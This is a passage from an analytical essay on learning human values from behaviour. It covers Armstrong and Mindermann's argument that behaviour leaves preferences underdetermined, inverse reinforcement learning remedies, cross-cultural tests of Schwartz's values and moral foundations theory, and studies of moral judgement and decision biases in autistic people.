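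An account that is almost as simple as another can still be far less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann count two accounts as comparably simple if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, but under Solomonoff's rule a difference of only twenty binary digits makes the shorter account about a million times more probable. If the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour generates it from his wants and weaknesses, the absurd accounts, which are built on top of that program, would be slightly longer and therefore far less probable. However, differences of this size depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the true account would be the shortest in some languages, but a programmer would already need to know the true account to choose such a language on purpose.

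Another objection is that the reversed twin argument would count equally against physics. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every charge, and nobody thinks this undermines physics. But nothing physicists want to know depends on which charge they call positive. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a forum post, Armstrong contrasts his purpose with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends ascribing beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them. Armstrong ascribes preferences to people in order to satisfy them, so for him the sign matters more than anything else.

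### When the way of choosing is known

Economists and machine-learning researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner, most often the noisily rational one. Even then, no amount of data on behaviour would determine the reward function. Take a person who has two possible situations and two possible actions in each. Two numbers describe her behaviour, the probability of choosing one of the actions in each situation. Describing her rewards, her patience and her beliefs about what her actions lead to takes eleven, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields.

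*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result on how much ambiguity about a person's rewards remains when an observer knows her beliefs and patience. The observer can choose any number for a situation, subtract it from her reward whenever she is in that situation, and add it to the rewards of actions that lead there, without changing her behaviour.

Suppose that each day of smoking leaves the smoker with a craving the next morning. One reward function gives him 2 for a day of smoking and nothing for a craving. Another gives him 7 for a day of smoking and minus 5 for a craving. If he cares about tomorrow as much as today, a day of smoking is worth a total of 2 under either function, so he smokes equally often. But cravings are bad for him only under the second function, so only that one implies that he would smoke more if he took a pill that prevents cravings.

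To resolve this ambiguity, an observer can watch the same person in two sufficiently different environments, such as with and without the pill. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that this is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. Some predictions about new circumstances are also the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, so a value learner could rely on those without knowing which function is correct.

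Another common remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is already known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a constraint of this kind to pick one reward function from all those that produce the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. They point out that anyone can get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, which is the noisily rational version of rewarding the smoker for whatever he does.

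New environments don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the observer in their argument already knows what the person would do in every environment. A recent result on intervention seems at first to contradict this. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward, while an observer sees only their choices.

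If two slot machines pay out 60% and 40% of the time, a player who registers 90% of his wins but mistakes 30% of his losses for wins will see them as paying out 66% and 54% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that his choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of a player who perceives every outcome correctly on machines that really do pay out 66% and 54% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore do no better than guess which player she is watching.

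The observer can do better if the bias depends on what the player already believes, as confirmation bias does. If she makes his favourite machine lose many times in a row, a clear-sighted player gives up on it, but a biased player who is confident enough explains the losses away and keeps playing. With enough forced losses, she can tell the two apart as reliably as she likes. The method fails for a player who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, because he reacts to forced losses just as a clear-sighted player does.

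Intervention works here because Biechy and colleagues assume that both players want to win and choose by the same known rule. If a player might instead want to lose, intervention would no longer show what he values. It also requires deliberately making things go wrong for people, which is acceptable in a game but hard to justify with their health or savings.

### What the extra assumptions cost

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation or from a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to learn people's values. One might be that a man who keeps trying to quit smoking wants to quit.

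But people's judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which answer to Allais's problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. An account of the smoker that rests on such judgements would partly describe the people who made them. An AI meant to serve people from many cultures would therefore need a way to decide whose judgements count.

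Researchers could take their assumptions from psychology instead, and some have built observers that infer steep discounting and preferences together. But psychologists' measurements of how steeply people discount the future don't settle whether the discounting is a mistake or a real preference for the present, which is a further judgement.

Another reply is to use evidence other than choices. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, suggest that people may find it easier to state their preferences correctly than to act on them rationally, so learning from statements may require weaker assumptions. The smoker's remark that he wants to quit is surely good evidence, but speaking is also behaviour, and the theorem allows for a man who reliably says the opposite of what he wants. Anyone who relies on the remark still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say,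 though this is far more plausible than assuming that they choose well.

Researchers might also look for a person's values in the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could find her motive in the code. If she wanted the money, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. If she wanted Bob to win, it would estimate her chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. The programmer would still have to know that the variables stand for what their names suggest. A brain has no named variables, so neuroscientists would first have to establish what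 a given signal represents.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx offers a third reply in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People value many things as means to others, and anyone who knows their more basic values can work out the rest. This is how he can be confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. In his formula, an outcome's value to a person is the value she places on it for its own sake plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at minus 10 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it.

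The proposal makes it possible to predict values people have never had occasion to show, but the theorem still applies to it. If every value in Miriam's case changes sign, so that she wants the flu and dislikes the vaccine, the formula still holds, and a planner that always picks what she values least would still get her vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx excludes this by assuming that people act to get what they want, and he also relies on prior information about their beliefs. When a man takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, the observer has to know whether he thought it was tuna. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for a smoker who falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless and would otherwise stop.

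Unlike Sezener's model, this one could turn out to be false. If Miriam learned that the vaccine was useless and still valued it as much as before, with no other reason to want it, that would count against the formula. Any specific claim about how people choose could also turn out to be false. For instance, a model that takes the smoker's discount rate from experiments with money predicts how he will respond to a price rise announced a year ahead, and that prediction may be wrong. To make a model that fits anyone testable, researchers have to add content of this kind from psychology and neighbouring sciences, and in that sense testability depends on realism and integration. But these tests check only predictions about what people will do. A model with every value reversed and a planner to match makes the same predictions, so researchers have to defend the choice between the two models by argument,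 starting from assumptions such as that people mostly mean what they say.

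## Schwartz's values and moral foundations tested across cultures

Sezener's model fits anyone because it doesn't specify what people value. Two psychological theories, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and moral foundations theory, instead name a short list of values in advance and use a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person holds each one. Researchers have given translations of both questionnaires to people around the world to check whether a list compiled in one place describes people in another. If people mostly mean what they say, their answers could show either theory to be wrong.

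### The Western-sample problem

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had drawn conclusions about all human beings from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who are unusual in many ways. For example, the developers of the first moral foundations questionnaire tested it on visitors to an English-language website. About 80% of these visitors lived in the United States, and most had a university education.

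Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, give an example of what such a sample can miss. In a 1987 study, Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A list of values compiled from American answers would not include this one. It might still belong under a broader heading such as purity, but researchers have to test whether that heading means the same thing to Brahmins and Americans.

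### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Earlier psychologists had published lists of values, including one of 36 by Milton Rokeach in 1973, but Schwartz thought these lists were more or less arbitrary. In 1992 he proposed a structure of ten values arranged in a circle, each blending into the next like the colours on a colour wheel.

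A value's place in Schwartz's circle depends on which other values people can pursue along with it. A commuter who buys a motorbike gets both excitement and pleasure, so stimulation and hedonism are next to each other. She also gives up some safety, so security is on the far side of the circle from stimulation. She can care about both excitement and safety, but one action will rarely serve both.

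In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested the new version on 6,059 people in ten countries. The table lists the values in four groups, in order around the circle. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation, hedonism |
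| Self-enhancement | achievement, power over people, power over resources |
| Conservation | face (protecting one's public image), personal security, security of society, tradition, following rules, not upsetting others |
| Self-transcendence | humility, protecting nature, justice for all people, tolerance, caring for people close to one, being dependable |

Hedonism, face and humility are on the borders between groups. Because the circle is continuous, Schwartz holds that the number of divisions depends on how much detail a researcher needs. The theory could therefore include a twentieth value, but it would be refuted if the values were in the wrong order around the circle.

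The order implies a pattern of correlations between the values. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers first subtract each person's average rating from all her ratings. Neighbouring values should then correlate positively, and the correlation should fall with distance around the circle until opposite values correlate negatively. Some negative correlations are inevitable because each person's adjusted scores add up to zero, so the evidence for the order comes from which pairs are negative. Ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so the prediction is quite specific.

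Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed values still applies. If everyone valued the opposite of what they reported, all the correlations would stay the same.

### Comparing answers from different countries

In Schwartz's current questionnaire, respondents read 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each value. One of these people wants to be wealthy, for instance. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The method is indirect because many people have never put their values into words. Researchers model each answer as

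answer = baseline + weight × strength of the value + random error

The weight is how much the answer rises when someone holds the value more strongly. The baseline is where the answers start, and it can vary with the translation or with local habits of answering.

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. It has three levels. Configural invariance requires the same descriptions to belong to the same values in every country, metric invariance also requires equal weights, and scalar invariance also requires equal baselines. Metric invariance without scalar invariance is like measuring temperature in Celsius in one town and Kelvin in another. The two scales have steps of the same size but different zeros, so people can compare how much each town warmed up, but they cannot tell from the readings which town is hotter. Researchers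 can likewise compare how tradition relates to age in Ghana and in Poland, but not the two countries' average scores for tradition.

### The test in 49 cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) analysed questionnaire answers from 53,472 people in 32 languages. Other researchers collected the answers between 2017 and 2020 for their own studies and agreed to share them in return for using the questionnaire. The samples cover many cultures but are far from representative of each one. Most were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit and often young. The average age was 19 in Georgia and 20 in Vietnam.

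When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the groups with equal weight and mapped the correlations, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. They then rotated each group's own map to match the combined one and scored the match. On the dimension that runs from personal to social concerns, all 49 groups scored above 0.90, the usual threshold for calling two structures the same. On the dimension that runs from growth to self-protection, 40 did, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85, a clear mismatch. These results strongly support the circle as an average pattern, but they support it less well in any single country, because the scores measure how closely a group resembles the average, not whether its own values came out in the right order.

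Metric invariance held for conservation and self-transcendence, and barely held for openness to change. Scalar invariance failed for all four groups of values, as Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected with so many countries. They therefore warn against comparing average scores between countries, but they think metric invariance is enough to compare the order of people's priorities. The second claim is more doubtful, since a shift in the baseline for one value would move that value up or down the order.

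The three self-enhancement values (achievement, power over people and power over resources) caused the most trouble, and the model separated them properly in only 22 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch got an acceptable fit in the others by allowing extra links between particular answers, but a fit obtained by changing the model after seeing the data is weak evidence for it. The model fitted better in countries with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure based on income, education and life expectancy (correlation 0.55). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where people are poor and insecure, they have more need to pursue their own interests, and fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less. If so, the list of 19 values fits some societies better than others. Humility failed differently, with answers to its three descriptions adequately consistent with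 each other in only 4 of the 49 groups.

People's priorities were nevertheless broadly similar. Benevolence (caring for people close to you), self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest, and tradition and power lowest, as in an earlier study of 62 countries. Even groups that ranked tradition unusually high typically scored it well below benevolence.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the questionnaire on the 19 values to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all 19 consistently. The European Social Survey uses a shorter version with only 21 descriptions, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) notes that researchers could distinguish only seven values with it.

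### Five moral foundations

Schwartz's list covers everything people might find important, including pleasure and wealth, while moral foundations theory concerns only judgements of right and wrong. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 after reviewing work in anthropology and evolutionary psychology. They held that people everywhere have a few basic moral intuitions, from which each culture builds its own morality. The original foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

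In 2013 the developers of moral foundations theory published five criteria for adding a foundation to their list. As Atari and colleagues summarise them, a foundation should be common in people's judgements of others' conduct, produce automatic feelings, and be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There should also be evidence that people are born prepared for it, and it should fit an existing evolutionary explanation.

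The criteria make the list less arbitrary, but they also rule out some counterexamples. A culture with no concern for purity would not count against moral foundations theory, because a foundation need not be universal. Finding a foundation missing from the list would not count against it either, because the developers expect to add more. They have written that there may be 74, 122, 27 or only five foundations, but certainly more than one. The theory's most testable claims are therefore about its questionnaire, which should distinguish the listed foundations wherever researchers use it.

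The first questionnaire often failed to do this. Half of its 30 items asked how relevant a consideration was to the respondent's moral thinking, and half asked for agreement with a statement. A test of the 20-item short form on students in 27 countries, which Atari and colleagues cite, found that it lacked the invariance needed to compare countries. In each of the first nine countries, the calculation broke down because it put at least one correlation between two foundations above 1, which is impossible. This usually means that the data contain fewer separate factors than the model assumes. A comparison of Iranians and Americans failed at all three levels of invariance, and the translators had difficulty with an item about acts being "unnatural".

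*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) came to the opposite conclusion using answers to the same short form from 30 societies. Atari and colleagues object that the researchers sorted those societies into two blocks, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The objection seems right to me in substance, because pooling averages out the differences between countries within each block and can make the two blocks look alike.

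### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues, including Haidt, accepted much of this criticism and started again with 116 new statements. They tried these on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, dropping the weaker ones in stages. They then tested the remaining 50 in 19 other countries, with about 200 people in each, chosen to match the population by age, gender and politics. The final version has 36 statements, six for each foundation.

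It also has six foundations, because they split fairness in two. Equality is the intuition that people should get the same treatment and outcomes. Proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. They argue that each meets the criteria for a foundation. For instance, both appear in young children and to some extent in other primates, and people react quickly and emotionally when someone violates either. The data support the split, since the correlation between the two averaged only 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A single fairness score would have hidden the difference between someone who wants equal pay for all and someone who wants the hardest worker to earn the most.

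The new questionnaire measures more consistently across countries, but not perfectly. Atari and colleagues used a method called alignment, which allows weights and baselines to differ between countries and looks for the solution with the fewest large differences. By a common rule of thumb, averages are comparable if no more than 25% of the weights or baselines differ. On baselines, care (5%), proportionality (11%), authority (17%), equality (22%) and loyalty (25%) passed, and purity (40%) failed. Schwartz and Cieciuch applied a stricter test, so these results do not show that moral foundations are more comparable across cultures than Schwartz's values.

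The statements used to measure purity help explain its failure. The two that reflect the common factor most strongly concern chastity and virginity before marriage. A statement that the body is like a temple was more closely tied to authority than to purity, and people in different countries responded to it differently. A high purity score therefore mostly reflects views about sex. That is narrower than the foundation's definition and does not obviously cover a Brahmin son's duties after his father's death.

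The revision also undermined an earlier finding from American data that the foundations form two clusters, with care and fairness in one and loyalty, authority and purity in the other. Researchers had often treated this division as basic. Atari and colleagues found two clusters in only three of the 19 countries (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), and Peru's clusters grouped the foundations differently. In the other 16, all six foundations formed a single cluster.

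### Differences between countries and within them

If most variation in values lay between countries, an AI could learn a good deal about a person from her nationality. Atari and colleagues publish the average and standard deviation of each foundation in each of the 19 countries, which is enough to check this. The table shows the share of variation that lies between countries, calculated as the variance of the country averages divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within countries.

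| Foundation | Share of variation between countries | Share without Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 14% | 7% |
| Equality | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | 14% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 18% | 12% |
| Authority | 17% | 8% |
| Purity | 30% | 29% |

On every foundation, most of the variation is between people in the same country. On a five-point scale, New Zealanders average 2.61 on equality and Nigerians 2.90. But if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen New Zealander would still score higher than a randomly chosen Nigerian about 42% of the time. Purity is the exception to this large overlap, as an Irish person would outscore an Egyptian only about 7% of the time. Random error in people's answers inflates the variation within countries, but correcting for it raises the shares of variation between countries only slightly, to between 11% and 34%.

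Japan has a large effect because it had the lowest average on five of the six foundations. Japanese people may care less about almost everything, or they may avoid the high end of the scale. Tests of invariance cannot distinguish these explanations, because they detect only items that shift relative to the others, and a habit of answering every item half a point lower produces the same scores as caring half a point less. The largest national differences are on purity, the foundation whose averages are least comparable, so the 30% is also the least trustworthy figure in the table.

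Religious groups differ about as much as nations do. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. Atari and colleagues attribute 46% of the variation in purity to differences between these three groups, but the averages and group sizes they report imply about 29%. Religion and country also overlap heavily, since most of the Muslims lived in four countries. Their conclusion that religious differences exceed national ones is therefore stronger than their data allow.

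All these figures describe people who answer online surveys. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caution that respondents were "educated enough to complete the surveys online". Educated internet users in Nairobi and Dublin may be more alike than Kenyans and Irish people in general, so the true differences between countries may be larger.

### Scores and behaviour

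A model of values should also help predict what people do. Atari and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked scores on the first questionnaire to voting, charitable giving and vaccine hesitancy. They tested the new version against other questionnaires rather than behavior, giving 1,410 people, mostly Americans, both versions and established scales for traits such as empathy, religiosity and authoritarianism. On average, the new version accounted for 37% of the variation in those scores and the old one for 30%.

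That is a clear improvement, but the 37% doesn't measure how well the questionnaire predicts behaviour. Some of the scales measure nearly the same thing as the questionnaire. Loyalty scores, for example, correlated 0.78 with a scale of group loyalty. Some respondents also seem to agree with whatever they read. Support for distributing rewards by merit correlated almost as strongly with equality scores (0.42) as with proportionality scores (0.50), which is hard to explain by people's values.

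The overlap with Schwartz's theory is more informative. The care foundation correlated 0.50 with his benevolence value, and the authority foundation correlated 0.76 with his combined items on tradition, obedience and social order. Two groups of psychologists who started from different ideas were measuring partly the same things, and integration requires this sort of agreement.

Schwartz's theory also gives a reason to expect little from any single score, since it holds that people act on trade-offs between the values at stake. Someone who cares a great deal about helping others may give nothing to charity if she cares even more about her family's security. The questionnaire supplies her scores on both values, but to predict her choice, a researcher also needs some idea of which values the situation brings into play.

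A recent experiment with language models raises a different doubt. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to answer as a person who greatly values one thing, such as power or tradition, and then gave them Schwartz's questionnaire. When they combined the answers into simulated populations, the ten values formed Schwartz's circle, with a similarity to human data of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The models also reproduced much of the pattern of links found in humans between values and behaviours such as donating and helping.

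The models have never had to choose between excitement and safety, so they must have picked up the pattern from text and from the instructions, which used Schwartz's own descriptions. Part of the circular pattern in people's answers could likewise come from the meanings of words, since anyone who understands "security" and "adventure" knows that they conflict. But the words may have these meanings because people have long had to choose between the two. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, though it suggests that questionnaires alone are weak evidence about motives. Studies of what people give up for their values would be better evidence.

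### Values the questionnaires cannot see

A questionnaire misses a value if a person could gain or lose it without any of their answers changing. The Brahmin son's duty may be an example, since he could come to reject it and still give the same answers about chastity, bad language and natural medicines.

Atari and colleagues name several candidate foundations that have no measure valid across cultures, including liberty, honour and ownership, and rival theories of where morality comes from have their own lists. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, counts filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents, as a separate component of values. It found 13 articles that measured filial piety and 34 that used Schwartz's theory. Moral foundations theory comes close to filial piety with a statement about obeying parents, which it places under authority, and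 Schwartz's theory comes close with the value of tradition. But a person can obey her parents as a child without believing that she must take them into her home when they are old.

The search for invariance can itself remove such values. Atari and colleagues dropped statements that did not fit their foundation in at least one country, which makes sense if the aim is to compare countries. But this rule will also drop statements about a value that matters enormously in one place and makes little sense elsewhere. A questionnaire that works equally well everywhere will therefore tend to cover what people everywhere have in common and leave out the differences that a study of individual variation is about.

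Researchers can look for values that a model leaves out by starting from the local culture. Atari and two colleagues did this in Iran, building a model of moral values from the bottom up after the first moral foundations questionnaire had fitted badly there. Researchers can then add an item for a missing value to an existing questionnaire and check whether it predicts something that the old scores do not. Schwartz's theory can also be tested through his claim that all values lie on a circle. A value that people clearly hold but that has no consistent neighbours or opposites would be evidence against the theory.

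Even a complete list of values would leave out much of what a value learner needs. Two sisters may both score 6 on caring for people close to them and still disagree about whether to tell their dying father his diagnosis. An AI helping the family would need to know what each sister thinks caring requires, which the scores don't show.

Country averages can also hide differences between people. Yehudai and colleagues cite a finding that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, so the idea of a typical holder of some value may describe only about half the population. If one person in fifty organised their values very differently from most people, this would barely affect a model fitted to 200 people per country. Autistic people, whose moral foundations scores researchers have studied separately, are a minority of about that size.

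## Autistic and other neurodivergent people as a test

Sotala names non-Western people and autistic people as two groups that a model of values might overlook. Autism is a developmental condition marked by differences in social communication and by repetitive or narrowly focused behaviour and interests. Autistic people might value different things from others, so a list of values compiled from typical subjects could leave theirs out. Or they might value the same things but choose differently, so a model of choice fitted to typical subjects would give the wrong values when applied to their choices. Psychologists have found only small differences in moral values, while the evidence on choices depends heavily on the task.

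### Moral values

Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, gave the first moral foundations questionnaire to 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults online. The team, which included Haidt, expected the two groups to score the same on care, because earlier work suggested that autistic people respond to another person's distress as strongly as anyone does, even though many find it hard to work out what someone else is thinking. They also expected autistic people to score higher on fairness, because many are drawn to systems of rules, and lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity), because many are isolated from groups.

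Care scores did not differ significantly between autistic and non-autistic women, or between autistic and non-autistic men. The other predictions held only for women, and only in part. Autistic women scored higher than other women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority, but not significantly lower on sanctity. The reported statistics imply gaps of about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen autistic woman would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic woman on fairness about 60% of the time. Autistic men did not differ significantly from other men on any foundation. The paper's abstract overstates these results by describing lower scores on all three group-related foundations without limiting the claim to women.

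Greenberg and colleagues also compared each person's fairness and care scores. Autistic women, autistic men and non-autistic men all favoured fairness, while non-autistic women favoured care. The lean towards fairness was about twice as strong in autistic men as in non-autistic men, so autism seems to go with a modest shift towards fairness in both sexes. The questionnaire does not separate equality from reward for merit, so it is unclear what autistic people want when they score high on fairness.

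A second sample of 7,595 people provides much less evidence about autism, because the team didn't ask them whether they had a diagnosis. The team sorted them by whether they described themselves as better at empathising or at analysing rule-based systems. Those who described themselves as better at analysing systems scored lower on care and, contrary to the prediction, on fairness. They were also more often libertarian. The paper ends by referring to autistic people's attraction to libertarian politics, although the team had not asked the autistic participants about politics.

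All the scores and diagnoses came from the volunteers' own reports. Men made up 46% of the autistic group but only about 28% of the other, so the team analysed the sexes separately. The team did not preregister the study by publishing its predictions and analysis plan in advance. It also does not report checking whether the scores measured the same thing in both groups (measurement invariance), so equal scores might not mean equal values.

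Findings in children are similar. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022) designed the study in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* with autistic people. They showed 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children, aged 8 to 12, short illustrated scenes of a child punching another, taking all the cookies or breaking a harmless convention by eating soup with a fork. The children said whether each act was bad, how bad it was and whether it deserved punishment. The two groups judged violations of all five foundations similarly, although Dempsey and colleagues had predicted that autistic children would care more about authority and purity, the reverse of what Greenberg and colleagues predicted for adults. However, a sample this small could detect only large differences, and autistic children showed a tendency to recommend punishment more often for harmless breaches of convention.

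### Averages that hide opposite effects

Two groups can have the same average judgement even if their members reach their judgements differently. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, looked for such differences in autistic adults by measuring alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. About 10% of the general population has alexithymia, compared with 40% to 65% of autistic people.

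Patil and colleagues compared how 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults answered dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Some dilemmas involved a mechanical act, such as diverting a trolley, and others involved direct force, such as pushing someone to his death. Both groups were more willing to kill by the mechanical act. Autistic participants agreed to use direct force about 12 percentage points less often than non-autistic participants, but with so small a sample this difference could not be distinguished from zero. Autistic participants also found every scenario more emotionally arousing, including practical ones with no moral content.

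Within the autistic group, people with more autistic traits were less willing to kill one person to save several, and people with more alexithymic traits were more willing. Patil and colleagues attribute the first effect to greater personal distress in tense situations, which makes people withdraw, and the second to less concern for the victim. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the group average.

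If this is right, an AI that assumed typical psychology would misread both kinds of person. It would attribute a refusal to concern for the victim, when the refusal might come from the person's own distress. It would assume that someone who agreed cared more about the number of lives saved, when he might just feel less for the person he would have to kill. Using the average for autistic people instead would not correct either mistake.

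The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Patil and colleagues fitted a model with several linked causes to data from only 15 people. They acknowledge that estimates from such a small sample are unstable, although a simpler analysis found the two effects in the same directions. They also cite an earlier study by Brewer and colleagues in which alexithymia predicted the moral judgements of non-autistic people but not those of autistic people.

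### Decoys and frames

The evidence that autistic people choose differently comes mostly from experiments on known biases. *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark, 2017) tested the effect of decoys. For example, if a shop sells one USB drive that lasts longer and another that holds more, the decoy could be a third drive that is slightly worse than the long-lasting one in both respects. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, but more people buy the long-lasting drive when it is there. Farmer and colleagues showed 90 autistic and 212 non-autistic adults ten pairs of products twice, with a decoy that favoured a different product each time.

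Autistic participants stuck to the same product more often, by 0.60 standard deviations. Their higher scores on a test of cognitive ability (10.8 out of 16, against 7.3) did not fully explain this. After Farmer and colleagues adjusted for ability, age and gender, autistic participants still had about one and a half times the odds of choosing consistently. They also took longer to choose, but this did not account for the difference either.

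The noisily rational model does not allow for decoy effects, so in this experiment it described autistic people better than typical ones. An engineer who corrected the model for typical psychology could make it worse for autistic people. Suppose a decoy usually adds 0.5 to the utility gap in favour of the option it favours, with β at 1, and an AI therefore subtracts 0.5 whenever a decoy is present. A woman buys the long-lasting drive 55% of the time when a decoy favours it, which implies an apparent gap of 0.2. After the correction, the AI concludes that she prefers the larger drive by 0.3. If decoys don't affect her, she actually prefers the long-lasting drive.

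*Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* (Shah, Catmur and Bird, 2016) tested the framing effect in 20 autistic adults and 20 non-autistic adults of similar age, IQ and alexithymia. A participant receives £50 and must either take a sure amount or gamble, with a 40% chance of keeping everything and a 60% chance of losing everything. The sure option reads "keep £20" in some trials and "lose £30" in others, which is the same outcome. People usually gamble more when they see the word "lose". Both groups did so, but the effect was 0.80 standard deviations smaller in the autistic group. A 2008 study had found a gap of 3.62, which now looks like a large overestimate. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* (Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues, 2024) found a gap similar in size to Shah and colleagues'. The change of wording raised gambling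 by 5 percentage points in 27 autistic adults and by 25 in 25 non-autistic adults.

*An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* summarizes other research reporting that autistic people are less likely to keep spending money on something that is failing. A popular explanation for these findings is that autistic people rely less on quick intuition and more on slow deliberation, as *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* (2016) argued from two studies.

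### Are autistic people more deliberate?

*Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism* (Taylor, Farmer and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on a much larger scale, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Three studies of about 200, 400 and 400 adults measured autistic traits in the general population. A fourth compared 200 people with a clinical diagnosis of autism to 200 without one, matched for age, sex and cognitive ability.

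Neither autism nor autistic traits predicted deliberate or intuitive answers in any of the four studies once Taylor and colleagues took cognitive ability into account. In one study, people with more autistic traits solved slightly more of the numerical puzzles, but the link disappeared after this adjustment.

Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, matched 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults on age, gender and non-verbal reasoning. Participants read about two children, each with a good or bad character and good or bad behaviour, and said which child was better. The two groups relied on behaviour equally often. On puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, the autistic group gave a median of 4 tempting wrong answers out of 7, against 2 for the non-autistic group. But another recent study, *Thinking, fast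 and slow on the autism spectrum*, compared 74 young autistic people with 132 others and still found more deliberate answers among the autistic participants.

Taylor and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on deliberation, because their samples were large and they matched the groups on ability. But they did not test decoys or frames, so their results count against the usual explanation of those effects, not against the effects themselves. It remains plausible that autistic people respond less to decoys, even after Farmer and colleagues adjusted for ability. The framing result rests on much smaller samples. Greater consistency does not make autistic people more rational in general. Farmer and colleagues point out that the other products on a shelf can be useful evidence of good value, and someone who ignores them loses that information.

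People's descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to how they reasoned. Autistic adults described themselves as less intuitive in Bastan and colleagues' study, by one standard deviation, and in three of Taylor and colleagues' comparisons, two of which used autistic traits instead of diagnoses. Bastan and colleagues suggest that autistic participants may have absorbed the stereotype that they are overly logical. They also mention that phrases such as "gut feelings" and "hunches" may not mean the same thing to both groups, which would be a failure of measurement invariance. An AI that interpreted people's choices based on how they say they make decisions would start with a mistaken view of many autistic people.

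### ADHD and waiting

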